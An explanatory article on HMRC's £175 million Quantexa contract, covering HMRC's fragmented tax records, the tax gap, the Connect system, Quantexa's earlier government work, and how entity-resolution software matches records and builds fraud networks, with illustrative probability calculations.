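# HMRC's £175 million Quantexa contract: matching tax records and detecting fraud with AI

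## The tax authority, its separate records and the tax gap

On 14 May 2026 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, announced a contract with Quantexa, a London software company, worth £175 million over up to ten years. According to Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Gives Quantexa £175 Million for Tax System, AI Upgrades* (2026), HMRC described the work as linking and analysing complex information across multiple systems. Press coverage tended to lead with fraud, and The Next Web's *The UK spent £900 million on Palantir* presented the purchase as a way to fix the "tax gap", the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay.

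HMRC collects Income Tax, National Insurance contributions, VAT, Corporation Tax and many duties, and it pays Child Benefit. HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) puts its revenue for the year at £966.4 billion and its customers at around 40 million individuals and 5.7 million businesses. Its staff carried out 306,000 compliance checks that year, or about one for every 150 customers. With so few checks, it matters a great deal whom HMRC chooses to check, and that choice depends on the information in its records.

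### Records kept tax by tax

The government created HMRC in 2005 by merging the Inland Revenue, which ran Income Tax and Corporation Tax, with Customs and Excise, which ran VAT. Each tax, which HMRC calls a "head of duty", already had its own computer system and its own way of numbering taxpayers. HMRC (2023) attributed its increasingly complex data structure to several decades of building and updating "in an organic way". The VAT mainframe that HMRC retired in 2025-26 had run for 50 years.

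Katherine Doyle, an invented sole trader, opens a bakery. She reports her profits through Self Assessment, where HMRC holds her name, home address and a ten-digit taxpayer reference. When her sales pass the VAT threshold, she registers for VAT and receives a nine-digit number attached to the shop's address and trading name, Harbour Bakes. She then hires two assistants, so she registers for Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages, and receives a third reference. She has married by then and fills in the form as Kate Brennan. If her National Insurance number is missing from one of these forms or has a wrong digit, HMRC has only the names and addresses to connect the records, and those differ.

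Some of the consequences are only inconvenient. When she moves house and tells one part of HMRC, another part keeps writing to her old address. HMRC receives around 500,000 telephone calls a year about basic matters such as incorrect or missing names and addresses. Other consequences concern tax. Suppose her VAT returns show sales of £140,000 and her Self Assessment return shows £95,000. Either figure is plausible for a bakery, so the problem is visible only when somebody compares the two. If HMRC fails to join records that belong to the same person, which is called a missed match, the difference stays hidden. If it instead makes a false match, by joining her Self Assessment record to the VAT record of a different Katherine Doyle, it sees a discrepancy that does not exist. Entity resolution is the task of deciding which records belong together.

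HMRC has been joining its records through a programme called the Unique Customer Record, which feeds them into a database called the Central Customer Registry. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs Overview 2024-25* (2025) reported that more than 135 million individual customer records had been brought together across five taxes. A year later HMRC counted 97 million "unique records" across 54 taxes, benefits and duties. The two totals appear to count different things, so the drop between them does not measure how many duplicates HMRC removed. The 97 million is also more than twice the number of customers HMRC says it has. Former taxpayers and dissolved companies probably explain part of the excess, and unmerged duplicates may explain some of the rest.

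### The tax gap and compliance yield

Two official measures run through any discussion of what better records might be worth, and people often confuse them.

The tax gap is HMRC's estimate of the difference between the tax that should in theory be paid and the tax that is paid. HMRC's *The tax gap and compliance yield* (2021) defines the theoretical amount as the tax that would be paid if everyone complied with both the letter of the law and HMRC's interpretation of what Parliament intended. Some of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about the law. For VAT and excise duties, HMRC's statisticians mostly compare the tax implied by consumer spending with the tax received. For most other taxes, they build the estimate from HMRC's operational data. The latest estimate, for 2024-25, is £59.2 billion, or 6.4% of the tax due.

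Compliance yield is HMRC's estimate of the revenue that would have been lost without its enforcement and prevention work and without policy changes to address non-compliance. It was £50.2 billion in 2025-26. Of the £48.0 billion total for 2024-25, only £14.2 billion was "cash expected" from identified past non-compliance (HMRC, 2025). Another £9.5 billion was losses prevented, for example by refusing false repayment claims, and £4.8 billion was the estimated effect of past checks on taxpayers' later behaviour. The remaining £19.5 billion came "upstream", from closing loopholes, prompting taxpayers before they file, and deterring others by winning court cases.

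HMRC's worked example shows how one investigation produces several of these figures. A company has under-declared its profits and owes another £2 million for each of three years. It pays the £6 million plus £1 million in interest and penalties, and HMRC records £7 million of cash expected. The company then installs a better accounting system and pays £2 million more in each later year. HMRC counts two years of that increase, adding £4 million. The total yield is £11 million, over a third of which depends on a judgement about how the company would otherwise have behaved.

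Yield can rise without the tax gap falling, so higher yield does not show that less tax is going missing. If criminals submit more false repayment claims and HMRC blocks them all, yield rises but the gap stays the same, because HMRC never pays out the money. In the estimates HMRC published in 2021, yield rose from 4.1% to 4.5% of the tax due between 2012-13 and 2013-14, and the gap rose from 6.7% to 7.1%.

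### Error, carelessness, evasion and criminal attack

HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) divides the tax gap among eight kinds of behaviour, using management information, assumptions and expert judgement. Four matter most for detection software, and the other four are avoidance, disputes over legal interpretation, non-payment, and the hidden economy, which covers sources of income that HMRC knows nothing about.

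Error is a mistake by someone who took reasonable care. HMRC can deal with it most cheaply before the return arrives. In 2025-26 it worked with commercial software providers and agents to support 3.2 million small businesses by showing prompts about business expenses to people completing their returns. HMRC estimates that these prompts, together with letters and other messages to 1.2 million customers, brought in £36.4 million that year. HMRC can use such prompts and messages without mapping how people and businesses are connected.

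Failure to take reasonable care is the largest category, at 35% of the latest estimate. Ross Martin's *Ignorance of tax rules bolsters the tax gap* defines this as carelessness or negligence in recording transactions or preparing returns, judged against the taxpayer's own knowledge and abilities. Comparing records across taxes can reveal a careless return, as it would for the bakery, but it will reveal an innocent one too. The comparison shows only that two numbers disagree, so an official has to look at the books and ask questions to find out why.

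Tax evaders leave out income on purpose, and competent ones make their returns agree with each other, so HMRC needs information the taxpayer did not supply. In Momentum Media's *HMRC Connect* (2025), Fiona Fernie, a partner at the accountancy firm Blick Rothenberg, gave the simple example of somebody who declares earnings of £25,000 but pays £75,000 into a bank account. Even this may not be deliberate, since the magazine *Tax Adviser* cites HMRC research which found that some of what the statistics class as evasion was not.

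Organised criminal attacks are a different problem because there may be no real business behind the claim. VAT repayments are the obvious target. HMRC paid out £115.7 billion of them in 2025-26, nearly all legitimate. That year it saw a marked increase in attempts by criminals to take control of newly registered VAT accounts before the rightful owners did. It estimated that it lost £46 million on VAT repayments and prevented a further £921 million in losses. A false claim can look ordinary by itself, but a bank account, address or director shared with a dozen other claims may reveal it. Mapping and searching such links is called network analysis. False claims also need to be caught quickly, since money is much harder to recover once it has been paid out. Success does not depend on software alone. In Operation Barbados, a £20 million VAT fraud that ended in 20 convictions, critical evidence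 came from hotel meetings at which the conspirators openly discussed inventing the numbers.

### Connect

HMRC already has a system, Connect, that looks for discrepancies and hidden links. HMRC introduced it in 2010. According to Computing's *Connecting the dots at HMRC*, the work finished in June 2011 and cost about £45 million over five years. The software came from SAS Institute, an American analytics company, and much of the expertise from Detica, a British consultancy that BAE Systems owned and later renamed BAE Systems Applied Intelligence. Capgemini managed the programme and integrated the systems. According to Capgemini's own figures in *Business intelligence technology helps HMRC increase yield* (2021), staff in the pilot found up to a fifth more Self Assessment cases to investigate than existing methods did, and used the system to help stop £330 million of fraudulent VAT repayments.

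HMRC does not publish a list of Connect's data sources. Computing reported soon after the launch that the system used tax data and information from other government departments, foreign tax authorities, credit reference agencies and online social networks. Later press reports, which Momentum Media collected but could not confirm, add bank and card records, the Land Registry, vehicle records, flight sales and online rental platforms. HMRC contradicted Computing's report on social networks in 2025, saying that it does not monitor social media in Connect, only in criminal investigations with legal oversight.

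An investigator who looks up a taxpayer in Connect can see that person's links to relatives, a company, a trust, bank details and an expensive car. BAE Systems' *Using Technology to Help HMRC Find More Tax Fraud* (2020) describes this as a single view of a taxpayer across investigations. Connect joins up records for compliance staff, but the underlying tax systems remain separate. It mainly saved investigators time, and Computing reported that work which once took weeks or months could take a day, sometimes minutes. HMRC calls Connect a "risking tool", meaning one that identifies and ranks risks, and says that it "isn't an AI tool" and is never the sole deciding factor in opening or directing an investigation.

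HMRC put the yield from Connect cases at about £4.6 billion in 2024-25, the figure most often cited for the system, against an annual average of £3.4 billion. It said around 4,300 staff used Connect. The law firm Pinsent Masons obtained these figures through a freedom of information request and reported them in *HMRC finds value in ‘big data’ after bringing in extra £4.6billion*. The firm described the yield as a rise of more than a third on the previous period, but it seems to have compared the yield with the annual average, which £4.6 billion exceeds by 35%, rather than with the year before.

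There are better reasons to be cautious about the £4.6 billion. It is yield, which can include losses prevented and estimates of future behaviour, although some reports called it tax recovered. It also covers every case in which Connect played a part, and officers might have found many of those with older methods, since the pilot produced at most a fifth more cases. It is also unclear what counts as a case. Pinsent Masons reported more than half a million in a year, whereas HMRC counted about 316,000 compliance checks in 2024-25. The best independent evidence is much older. The National Audit Office (2012) found that new data-matching technology had delivered £1.4 billion of additional yield by 2011, close to the £1.5 billion Computing reported for Connect. That supports the view that the system repaid its cost many times over in its early years, but it is weak evidence of how much Connect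 adds now. The £10 billion that HMRC credits to AI and advanced analytics in 2025-26 is a single total for all such tools, so it doesn't show Connect's share.

### Quantexa, and whether it replaces Connect

Vishal Marria founded Quantexa in London in 2016, after working at BAE Systems and then at the accountancy firm EY, where he led technology programmes against financial crime for international banks. Quantexa's first users were banks trying to detect money laundering, and HSBC was an early customer. Launderers move money through shell companies whose ownership is hard to trace, so a bank has to work out which customers, companies and accounts are connected before it can see the pattern. Quantexa now sells the same approach to telecommunications firms and governments as "decision intelligence". Quantexa (2026) reports a staff of over 800. In City AM's *Quantexa chief says £175m HMRC deal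 will ‘protect taxpayers’ money’*, Marria said his company supplies "the foundation to the house" for HMRC, arguing that AI applied directly to fragmented data will disappoint.

No official source says that Quantexa's software will replace Connect. HMRC's description of the award does not say so, and neither does Quantexa's announcement or the statement by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in Horton (2026), *HMRC signs £175m Quantexa deal to build “sovereign” AI and data platform*. HMRC did decide in 2021 to replace the VAT and Self Assessment parts of Connect with new tools from a different supplier, SAS. HMRC's *Accounting Officer Assessment Summary* (2021) explains that many components were over ten years old and could not keep pace with changes in the tax system. The VAT and Self Assessment parts help assess repayment claims, of which there were around 5.5 million in 2019-20, worth over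 £80 billion.

HMRC has also continued to buy detection work from BAE Systems. It paid the company for a year of "network tuning" on Connect to March 2025, and in February 2026 it published a contract with BAE for a 12-month pilot, part of HMRC's *Stage 3 Pilot* (2026), to develop ways of identifying deliberate evasion. In Pinsent Masons' *UK firms warned following HMRC AI-powered tax crackdown*, published after the Quantexa award, the tax lawyer Ian Robotham still described Connect as a working system and a source of targets for investigation. The two systems will most likely run side by side for at least some years, with Quantexa's software linking the records and Connect among the systems that could use them. HMRC has not published a plan that would confirm this.

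## HMRC's own matching tool and the first Quantexa contract, 2023 to 2025

HMRC started the Unique Customer Record programme in April 2021 to create a single record for each taxpayer, whether a person or an organisation. The record would hold their name and address, the taxes they are enrolled for, and any money they owe HMRC or HMRC owes them. The online "single customer account", where taxpayers are supposed to see all their tax affairs together, depends on such a record. Under the plan HMRC published in 2023, software would compare combinations of identifiers and personal details to check whether a customer already had a record in two central systems, the National Insurance and PAYE Service and the Enterprise Tax Management Platform. It would then merge any duplicates.

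Jim Harra, then HMRC's chief executive, approved the programme in July 2023 as value for money "on balance". The government's project reviewers had rated it Amber that January, the middle of three ratings. In figures for March 2024, HMRC (2025) put the whole-life cost at £81 million, down from £96 million, and the expected benefits at £175 million of extra tax and compliance yield. The planned end date had moved from May 2024 to March 2025. The rating was still Amber, which HMRC attributed to tight timelines for buying and delivering new technology, most likely the replacement for a matching tool it had just built.

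### The in-house tool

HMRC deployed the tool, called the Enterprise Matching Tool (EMS), in November 2023. EMS compared first and last names, business names, tax identifiers, addresses and dates of birth. It could match individuals with no business interest, such as an employee taxed only through PAYE, but not the self-employed, partnerships or companies, so it could not have matched Katherine Doyle's bakery.

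HMRC explained the difficulty in the award notice for the contract that followed, published on the government's public contract register (Contracts Finder, 2025). No single identifier is shared by every tax, which is a particular problem for organisations, sole traders and partnerships. With companies, it may not even be obvious what counts as a match, because the legal entity responsible for a corporation's tax on capital gains can be different from the one registered for VAT. For example, a group of companies can share one VAT registration while each company files its own Corporation Tax return. Matching software has to link these companies without merging them into one record.

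Extending EMS to these cases would have taken significant work on its limited functions and its encryption. EMS was already expensive to run and maintain, and HMRC concluded that it "no longer represents a return on investment". HMRC was also concerned about low-confidence matches, where two records look alike but may not belong together, because they create exceptions that operational staff have to deal with. A person can usually tell whether two records belong together, but HMRC has far too many to check by hand. Its Technical Design Authority, an internal body, endorsed replacing EMS with a commercial entity resolution product.

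These are sensible reasons, but HMRC gave them to justify a purchase and did not state what EMS cost to run, how many matches were low-confidence or how often the tool was wrong. Without those figures, outsiders have no baseline for judging whether the replacement works better. The timing is also odd, because bidding for the replacement closed on 28 June 2024, less than eight months after EMS went into use. HMRC may have known from the start that the tool would cover only the simplest cases, or it may have found out quickly.

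HMRC already had experience of matching data. The platforms it uses to choose and support tax investigations draw on more than 100 datasets, according to the National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025). But a programme that merges customer records has to get the links right before merging them, whereas an investigator can work with a probable link and check it before acting.

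### Quantexa's earlier work on Covid loan fraud

When HMRC hired Quantexa, the company had worked for the UK government for about three years, mainly on fraud in the Bounce Back Loan Scheme. Under this pandemic scheme, banks lent small businesses about £47 billion in loans of up to £50,000. Applicants certified their own turnover. The government guaranteed the loans in full, so lenders had little financial reason to look for fraud after paying out.

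In *Corporate Witness Statement of Mark Cheeseman*, Cheeseman (2025) gave the UK Covid-19 Inquiry an account of the government's response. He heads the Public Sector Fraud Authority, which grew out of a Cabinet Office counter-fraud team. In July 2020 the team proposed a broad programme of data analysis. The Treasury and the business department had concerns, and in September the programme narrowed, against the team's advice, to fraud by organised crime. This narrower focus made links between borrowers more important.

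The Cabinet Office began a trial of Quantexa's software in early 2021, according to Quantexa's *U.K Cabinet Office Is Making Gains in the Fight Against Covid-19 Fraud*. Computer Weekly reported that the contract covered ten users and did not allow for a full production system. Officials loaded more than 100 million data items, including the list of government-guaranteed loans and the Companies House register of companies and directors. The software produced an initial set of 250 networks of people and businesses with suspected links to loan fraud.

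The only measured outcome comes from Quantexa itself. Its *Initial Investigation Into COVID-19 Loan Schemes Uncovers £14m in Fraud* gives the value of loans that the Cabinet Office, working with Quantexa and the lenders, confirmed as fraudulent, not the amount recovered. The £14 million is about 0.03% of the sum lent, though the trial was not meant to examine every loan. If lenders checked all 250 networks, the average is £56,000 per network, which is little more than one loan of the maximum size and low for organised crime, but they may have checked only some of the networks. Quantexa's *Grants, benefits and other payments* advertises a return of ten to one in the first 12 months. If the £14 million is the benefit in that ratio, the cost was about £1.4 million, and the return is fraud detected rather than money recovered.

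Official figures give the networks no separate credit. The Cabinet Office team shared the 250 networks, all of limited companies, with lenders in March 2022. It later identified 97 high-risk networks of sole traders and sent lenders the first five in October 2024. Cheeseman puts the audited savings of the whole analytics programme at £429 million, and four simpler measures account for all of it:

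| Measure | Audited savings |
|---|---|
| Objecting when companies with unpaid loans apply to dissolve | £191.0 million |
| Warning signs in existing loans, such as dormant accounts | £143.3 million |
| Flagging young companies with no credit history and a recent change of director | £54.5 million |
| Checking that a company existed before the scheme's cut-off date | £40.3 million |

The networks may have helped with recoveries that nobody attributed to them, and any result depended on lenders following up. But the audited money came from comparing the loan book with company records and applying fairly simple rules. Those comparisons were probably easy because every company has a registration number. Many of HMRC's records have no such common number, so the Covid work is weak evidence of how well Quantexa's software would match them.

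Another pilot in the same programme shows the limits of what a match can prove. It used HMRC data but, as far as Cheeseman's account shows, not Quantexa's software. Officials compared the turnover stated on a random sample of loan applications with company tax returns. In the usable part of the sample, 52% of borrowers had taken more than their turnover allowed, even with a 25% tolerance, and lenders had flagged none of them as suspected fraud. The officials could not conclude that these borrowers had lied to the bank, because the two turnover figures covered different periods, somebody could have made a mistake, and some businesses might have told the bank the truth and under-reported to HMRC.

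The government still bought more from Quantexa. In January 2023 the Cabinet Office's *Cutting edge data and AI tech to help government hunt down fraudsters* announced a £4 million contract for the Public Sector Fraud Authority. The notice on Contracts Finder (2023) gives a maximum of £3,462,000 over four years, including every extension, and the £4 million may have included VAT. The contract paid for a Single Network Analytics Platform for use across government and by UK banks. By March 2024, when the government announced an upgrade, Quantexa (2024) was promoting the platform as a way to find organised crime and sanctions evasion. The government does not appear to have published any savings from the platform.

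### The contract of September 2024

HMRC signed its own contract with Quantexa on 19 September 2024, for £1,998,161 over two years, about a fortieth of the programme's whole-life cost. It was a call-off contract under a framework agreement that had already set the eligible suppliers and basic terms. HMRC published the award notice only in January 2025 and did not state in it how many firms had competed or why it chose Quantexa.

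The software was to join records from four tax systems: personal tax, VAT, Self Assessment and employer payrolls. The joined records would go into the Central Customer Registry, which was to hold a "single version of the truth" about individuals and organisations. HMRC's *Unique Customer Record Entity Resolution COTS Contract* (2024) lists three uses for them: tax compliance, contacting customers, and letting people deal with all their taxes through one online account. Its statement of purpose does not mention fraud, although compliance work could include it.

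HMRC paid for installation by the day, up to a cap, and paid a fixed licence fee each year in advance. It redacted how the price was split between the two. Service credits, which reduce a supplier's charges when its service falls short, applied to neither. HMRC and Quantexa left the detailed success criteria to workshops after signing.

Under the technical specification, HMRC would supply its existing records as structured files, and Quantexa would load them in one large batch. The system would then take in daily updates containing only what had changed. If Katherine Doyle corrected her address on a Monday, the matching software might not use the new one until Tuesday. A day's delay hardly matters for keeping customer records in order, but it would limit the system's use in stopping a false repayment claim before HMRC pays it.

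Quantexa would then build "compounds", its word for the combinations of fields that link records, such as surname with date of birth. It would also set up network generation, which connects the people and organisations that the matching has identified. After launch it would tune the compounds again, using reports from the staff who worked with the results. Quantexa insisted on access to real taxpayer records during development because invented data poorly reflects how real people misspell names and move house.

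Two limits in the specification left this contract far short of a fraud detection system. Quantexa would not process PDFs or other unstructured data, which ruled out scanned letters and the free text of case notes. It would also set up its Entity Explorer, a screen for examining matched records and their links, only for configuring and tuning the software. HMRC was therefore buying software to generate networks, but the contract did not give investigators a tool for searching them.

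HMRC kept much of the work and most of the operational risk:

| Work | HMRC | Quantexa |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Provides and supports the development, pre-production and live environments | Installs its software in the first two and checks that it runs |
| Data | Supplies the records and explains their format | Reviews their quality and reports problems |
| Development | Sets priorities with Quantexa and supplies two trained engineers | Builds and configures the matching |
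| Testing | Runs the integration, user acceptance and security tests | Tests during development and fixes faults in its software |
| Live running | Installs the live system, switches it on and manages the service | Supports the system only if both sides add this to the contract |

HMRC had told the market that it wanted "software as a service", which normally means that the supplier runs the product and the customer logs in. Instead, it signed a licence for standard software that it would host and operate itself. This gave HMRC more control but required staff who understood the system. The two HMRC engineers had to pass Quantexa's training before joining the project, and the company's engineers were to coach them while working alongside them in two-week stages. The aim was to make HMRC self-sufficient, although two engineers is few for a system meant to cover most of the country's taxpayers.

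### Results and expiry

HMRC was due to have the environments and real data ready by 1 November 2024, five months before the planned end of the Unique Customer Record programme. HMRC does not appear to have published the date the Quantexa system went live, or any figures for matches, errors or staff time saved.

The closest thing to a result from the contract is the National Audit Office's count of 135 million joined records for 2024-25, but the auditors did not credit Quantexa with it. The count covers five taxes, while the contract covered only four tax systems and started almost halfway through that financial year. EMS, which could already match individuals, had been running since the previous November and may have produced many of the matches. HMRC bought the new software to handle sole traders and organisations, but the count does not show how well it does this.

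The public contract record also does not show whether Quantexa supported the live system. Contracts Finder's *UCR Entity Resolution* (2025) has not changed since February 2025 and shows no extension or variation, although the parties had intended to add that support through a variation. They may have agreed one without publishing it, or HMRC may have supported the system alone.

The contract expired on 18 September 2026, four months after HMRC announced the £175 million award. HMRC does not appear to have said whether it extended the old contract, let it lapse or moved the work to the new one. It most likely moved the work, because the licence lasted only two years and HMRC would have needed another to keep using the software. The stated aims of the larger award also fit the smaller one. An HMRC spokesperson quoted in Global Government Forum's *A blueprint for how the UK government deploys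 AI at scale* said they included less duplication and better links between customer information held in different systems.

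## How the software matches records and finds fraud networks

HMRC does not appear to have published which fields its Quantexa system compares, or how strong the evidence must be before the system joins two records. The general method is public, and Quantexa has described its version in slides, product guides and posts by its staff. Such software cleans the fields in each record, chooses pairs of records worth comparing, scores each pair and groups matching records into entities, each representing one person, company or address. To look for fraud, it then links the entities into networks and scores the networks.

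### Cleaning the records and choosing pairs

Two records will not match if they hold the same fact in different forms. Quantexa's *Unify* guides describe a version of its software that runs inside Microsoft's Fabric data service. This version splits "Michael Greene" into a forename and a surname, removes punctuation, and changes "America" and "United States" to "US". Addresses take more work to standardise. *Catch me if you can!* (Voets, 2024), a Quantexa presentation at an EU agency's event, listed 15 ways of writing one address on the Champs-Élysées.

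Cleaning can also remove information that matters. Unify drops generic words such as "Ltd", so if Katherine Doyle turned her bakery into a company, Harbour Bakes and Harbour Bakes Ltd would look the same after cleaning, although HMRC has to tax them separately. Other values should be removed because they carry no information. *Why Your Data Integration Graph Needs Entity Resolution*, a Quantexa article by Maisey, gives the example of two John Smiths born on 1 January 1960. A bank clerk might know that the system enters this date whenever the real one is missing, so the matching dates are not evidence that the two records belong to the same person.

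Comparing every record with every other is impractical. Forty million records form about 800 trillion possible pairs (40,000,000 × 39,999,999 ÷ 2). A computer that compared a million pairs a second would need about 25 years, and nearly all of the comparisons would be between people with nothing in common.

Matching software therefore uses "blocking", which means comparing only records that share something, such as a date of birth. If birth dates were spread evenly over 80 years, about 1,370 of the 40 million people would share each date. Comparing only people with the same birth date leaves about 27 billion pairs, which a large computer system can handle.

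Blocking reduces the number of comparisons but can miss true matches. If a clerk mistyped Katherine Doyle's date of birth on one form, the software would never compare that form with her other records, even if everything else agreed. Engineers reduce this risk by running several blocking rules and comparing any pair that passes at least one. Suppose 5% of true pairs disagree on date of birth, and 28% disagree on surname or postcode. If these errors were independent, using one rule that requires the same date of birth and another that requires the same surname and postcode would miss only 1.4% of true pairs. In practice, errors tend to occur together on badly completed forms, so the loss would probably be higher.

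### Scoring a pair

Many methods for scoring a pair descend from a model that two statisticians, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, published in 1969. It needs two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people marry, move and make typing errors. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to two different people, so it measures coincidence. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, part of the manual for free matching software from the Ministry of Justice, combines them into a "match weight":

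match weight = log₂(prior odds) + log₂(m₁/u₁) + log₂(m₂/u₂) + …

The prior odds are the odds of a match before any fields are compared. Each field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the weight, and each field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Each extra point of weight doubles the odds of a match. A total weight of W corresponds to a match probability of 2^W / (1 + 2^W), so a weight of zero means a 50% probability.

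The figures below are illustrative and do not come from HMRC. The example compares one record for Katherine Doyle with a second record picked at random from 40 million, one of which is also hers.

| Evidence | m | u | m/u | Weight added | Chance of a match so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (prior odds of 1 in 40 million) | | | | −25.3 | 0.0000025% |
| Surname agrees | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | +9.8 | 0.002% |
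| Date of birth agrees | 0.95 | 0.000034 | 27,941 | +14.8 | 39% |
| Postcode agrees | 0.8 | 0.0000006 | 1,333,333 | +20.3 | 99.9999% |

A record that agrees with hers on surname and date of birth has only a 39% chance of being a match, because other people share both by coincidence. About 40,000 of the 40 million people share her surname, and on average 1.36 of those also share her date of birth. Her own second record agrees on both fields with a probability of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, so a record that agrees on both is more likely to belong to a stranger. If the postcode then disagrees, perhaps because she has moved, the chance of a match falls to 11%.

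The chance that two records belong to the same person also depends on how common the surname is. When the records agree on surname and date of birth, the chance is 6% for a surname that one person in 100 has, and 98% for one that one person in 100,000 has. Splink can adjust its weights for this. Without the adjustment, people with common names would have more false matches than everyone else.

The bakery is an even harder case. Katherine's Self Assessment record and the payroll record of "Kate Brennan" share a date of birth but have different surnames, and their postcodes differ because one gives the shop's address. On the same figures, the chance of a match is about 1 in 70,000. If both forms had the same mobile number, with an m of 0.7 and a u of 1 in 20 million, the chance would rise to 99.5%. Extra fields can therefore find a match that names and addresses would miss, as long as the number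 is Katherine's and not her accountant's.

Names rarely have to agree exactly. A common measure, Jaro-Winkler similarity, runs from 0 to 1 and gives extra credit when two words start with the same letters. It can score two different names higher than two forms of the same name. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, notes that "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97 while "Robert" and "Bob" score 0.50. "Kate" and "Katherine" score 0.87. The software can treat such a score as partial agreement, with its own m and u, or look the names up in a list of known variants.

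Splink usually estimates m and u from the records with a procedure called expectation-maximisation. The procedure starts with rough guesses and uses them to work out how likely each pair of records is to match. It then recalculates how often each field agrees among the likely matches and among the rest, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. It does not need pairs that people have already labelled as matches or non-matches, but without such pairs nobody can measure how often the finished system makes mistakes.

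### Relatives at one address

Adding up the weights is valid only if the fields agree or disagree independently. Families break this assumption. Suppose Katherine's mother, Margaret Doyle, lives with her, and the software compares only surname, date of birth and postcode. The surname and postcode agree. The different date of birth cuts the odds by a factor of 20, but the model still gives a 60% chance that mother and daughter are the same person.

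The error comes from treating the shared surname and the shared postcode as independent evidence. In this example, about 24 people live in each postcode. If two of them are Katherine's relatives with the same surname, the chance that a neighbour shares her surname is about 1 in 12, but the model assumed 1 in 1,000. The surname should multiply the odds by 11 instead of 900, which lowers the chance of a match to below 2%. Health Samurai, which makes software for matching patient records, warns users that using related fields can count the same evidence more than once.

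Comparing forenames helps, but it is not always enough to tell two people apart. Twins who live together share a surname, date of birth and postcode, which gives a match probability of 99.9999% in the table above. If a different forename then reduces the odds tenfold, the probability is still more than 99.99%. Engineers therefore often add explicit exceptions. Microsoft's *Define matching rules for data unification* uses twins as its example and shows how to block a match when the forenames differ. That exception would also separate Kate from Katherine unless the software treated one as a short form of the other.

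### How one false match merges two groups

After scoring the pairs, the software groups the records that belong to one entity. The usual rule is that if record A matches B, and B matches C, all three belong together. This can find links that direct comparison would miss. In an example from Voets, "Johnathan Smith" shares a date of birth with "John Smith", and "John Smith" shares an identity number and an address with "Johnny Smyth". The first and last records have only a loosely similar name in common, but the middle record connects them.

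The same rule spreads mistakes. Suppose HMRC has five records for Katherine Doyle the baker and four for Katherine Doyle the nurse. There are 20 possible pairs between the two groups, and a single false match merges all nine records. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of a false match, the chance of merging the two women's records would be about 2%. The problem grows with the database, because ten times as many records make about a hundred times as many pairs but only about ten times as many true matches.

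The pattern of links often reveals the mistake. The baker's five records will mostly match each other, and so will the nurse's four, with only one link between the two groups. In *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) tested 11 ways of forming groups on three artificial datasets and on 6.9 million South African records of HIV-related laboratory tests. Three methods that look for tightly connected clusters were among the most accurate, reducing linkage errors by up to 66% compared with the usual rule. But the researchers tuned each method on records whose true owners they already knew. HMRC would know the true owners only for any sample its staff had checked.

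### Where to set the threshold

Someone also has to choose how likely a match must be before the software accepts it. Raising this threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. Splink and similar programs calculate the probability of a match, but the choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a false match does harm F and a missed match does harm M, it makes sense to join two records when the probability exceeds F / (F + M).

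If HMRC wrongly merges two customers' records, it could send one person's tax details to the other. If that is 99 times as bad as leaving a duplicate, HMRC should merge records only when they are at least 99% likely to belong to the same person. Investigators can check a link before acting on it, so for them missing a real link might be four times as bad as wasting time on a false one. In that case, their searches should include any link that is at least 20% likely to be real. The pair in the worked example, with a 39% chance of being a match, should therefore appear in an investigator's search but should not be merged into one customer record.

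Quantexa recommends its "Fuzzy" setting for checking customers against a financial crime watchlist, where people will review the results. It recommends "Strict" for building a master list of customers that may trigger letters or other automatic actions. No setting can guarantee that there will be no incorrect matches when records contain wrong or shared details, although Quantexa states that Strict does.

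In the award notice for its first Quantexa contract, published on Contracts Finder in January 2025, HMRC stated that effective entity resolution would reduce both false matches and missed matches. Better data or a better method of weighing it can reduce both, but moving a threshold cannot. HMRC was paying Quantexa to provide such a method.

### Quantexa's compounds

Quantexa's method differs from the Fellegi-Sunter model, at least as the company presents it. According to Voets, the software first turns raw data into "elements", such as a surname, a house number or a code for how a name sounds. It then combines elements into "compounds", such as forename, surname and telephone number; date of birth and company name; or a national identifier by itself. The presentation mentions more than 400 compounds. SAS, which supplied the software behind HMRC's Connect, uses the same terms in its *Real-Time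 Entity and Network Generation Action Set*, which also defines compounds made of elements.

Quantexa's public documents do not set out the full algorithm, but they suggest that two records join the same entity when they produce the same value, or key, for an accepted compound, unless an exclusion rule keeps them apart. The software would then largely avoid having to compare 800 trillion pairs of records. With 400 compounds, 40 million records produce at most 16 billion keys, which a large computer system can sort to find repeats. An official could also explain a link easily by pointing to the exact combination that caused it.

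The weakness is that each compound has to be reliable enough to match two records on its own. Surname with date of birth would be a poor compound for HMRC, since a match on it has only a 39% chance of being right in the worked example. Two records that agree loosely on many fields, but fully on no compound, would not be matched.

*Auto-coldlisting*, a post by Sian Jones for Quantexa's users, describes a feature that switches off a particular compound value when other details show that it is joining different people. Suppose an accountant puts her own telephone number on all her clients' returns, and two of the clients are called John Smith. The compound of forename, surname and telephone number would merge the two men, but the software would ignore that value because their dates of birth differ. Jones recommends using names and birth dates for this test. Postcodes and telephone numbers are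 less suitable because one person can reasonably have several.

Quantexa also offers a tool that scores each entity from 0 to 100 for signs of false matches, and another that searches for similar entities that may belong together. Quantexa's *Entity Resolution Configuration & Parsing Health Checks* tells project teams to repeat their checks throughout a system's life and to keep changing the sample of entities they review. The company's engineers evidently expect errors to occur and to change with the data.

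Results also depend on how each customer sets up the software. Quantexa supplies standard elements and compounds, and each project adds others to suit its data. Customers can also adjust the matching settings, scoring models, rules and thresholds, according to the listing for *Health & Social Care*, a Quantexa health data product on the government's G-Cloud marketplace. A good result at a bank therefore does not show how well the software works on tax records.

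### Entities rebuilt for each request

A conventional system works out once which records belong to Katherine Doyle, stores the answer and keeps it up to date. Quantexa's most distinctive claim is that its software can work this out again from the underlying records each time a user asks. According to Quantexa's *What is Entity Resolution and How Does It Transform Data Into Value?*, the software uses only the sources that user may see and matches records as strictly as the task requires.

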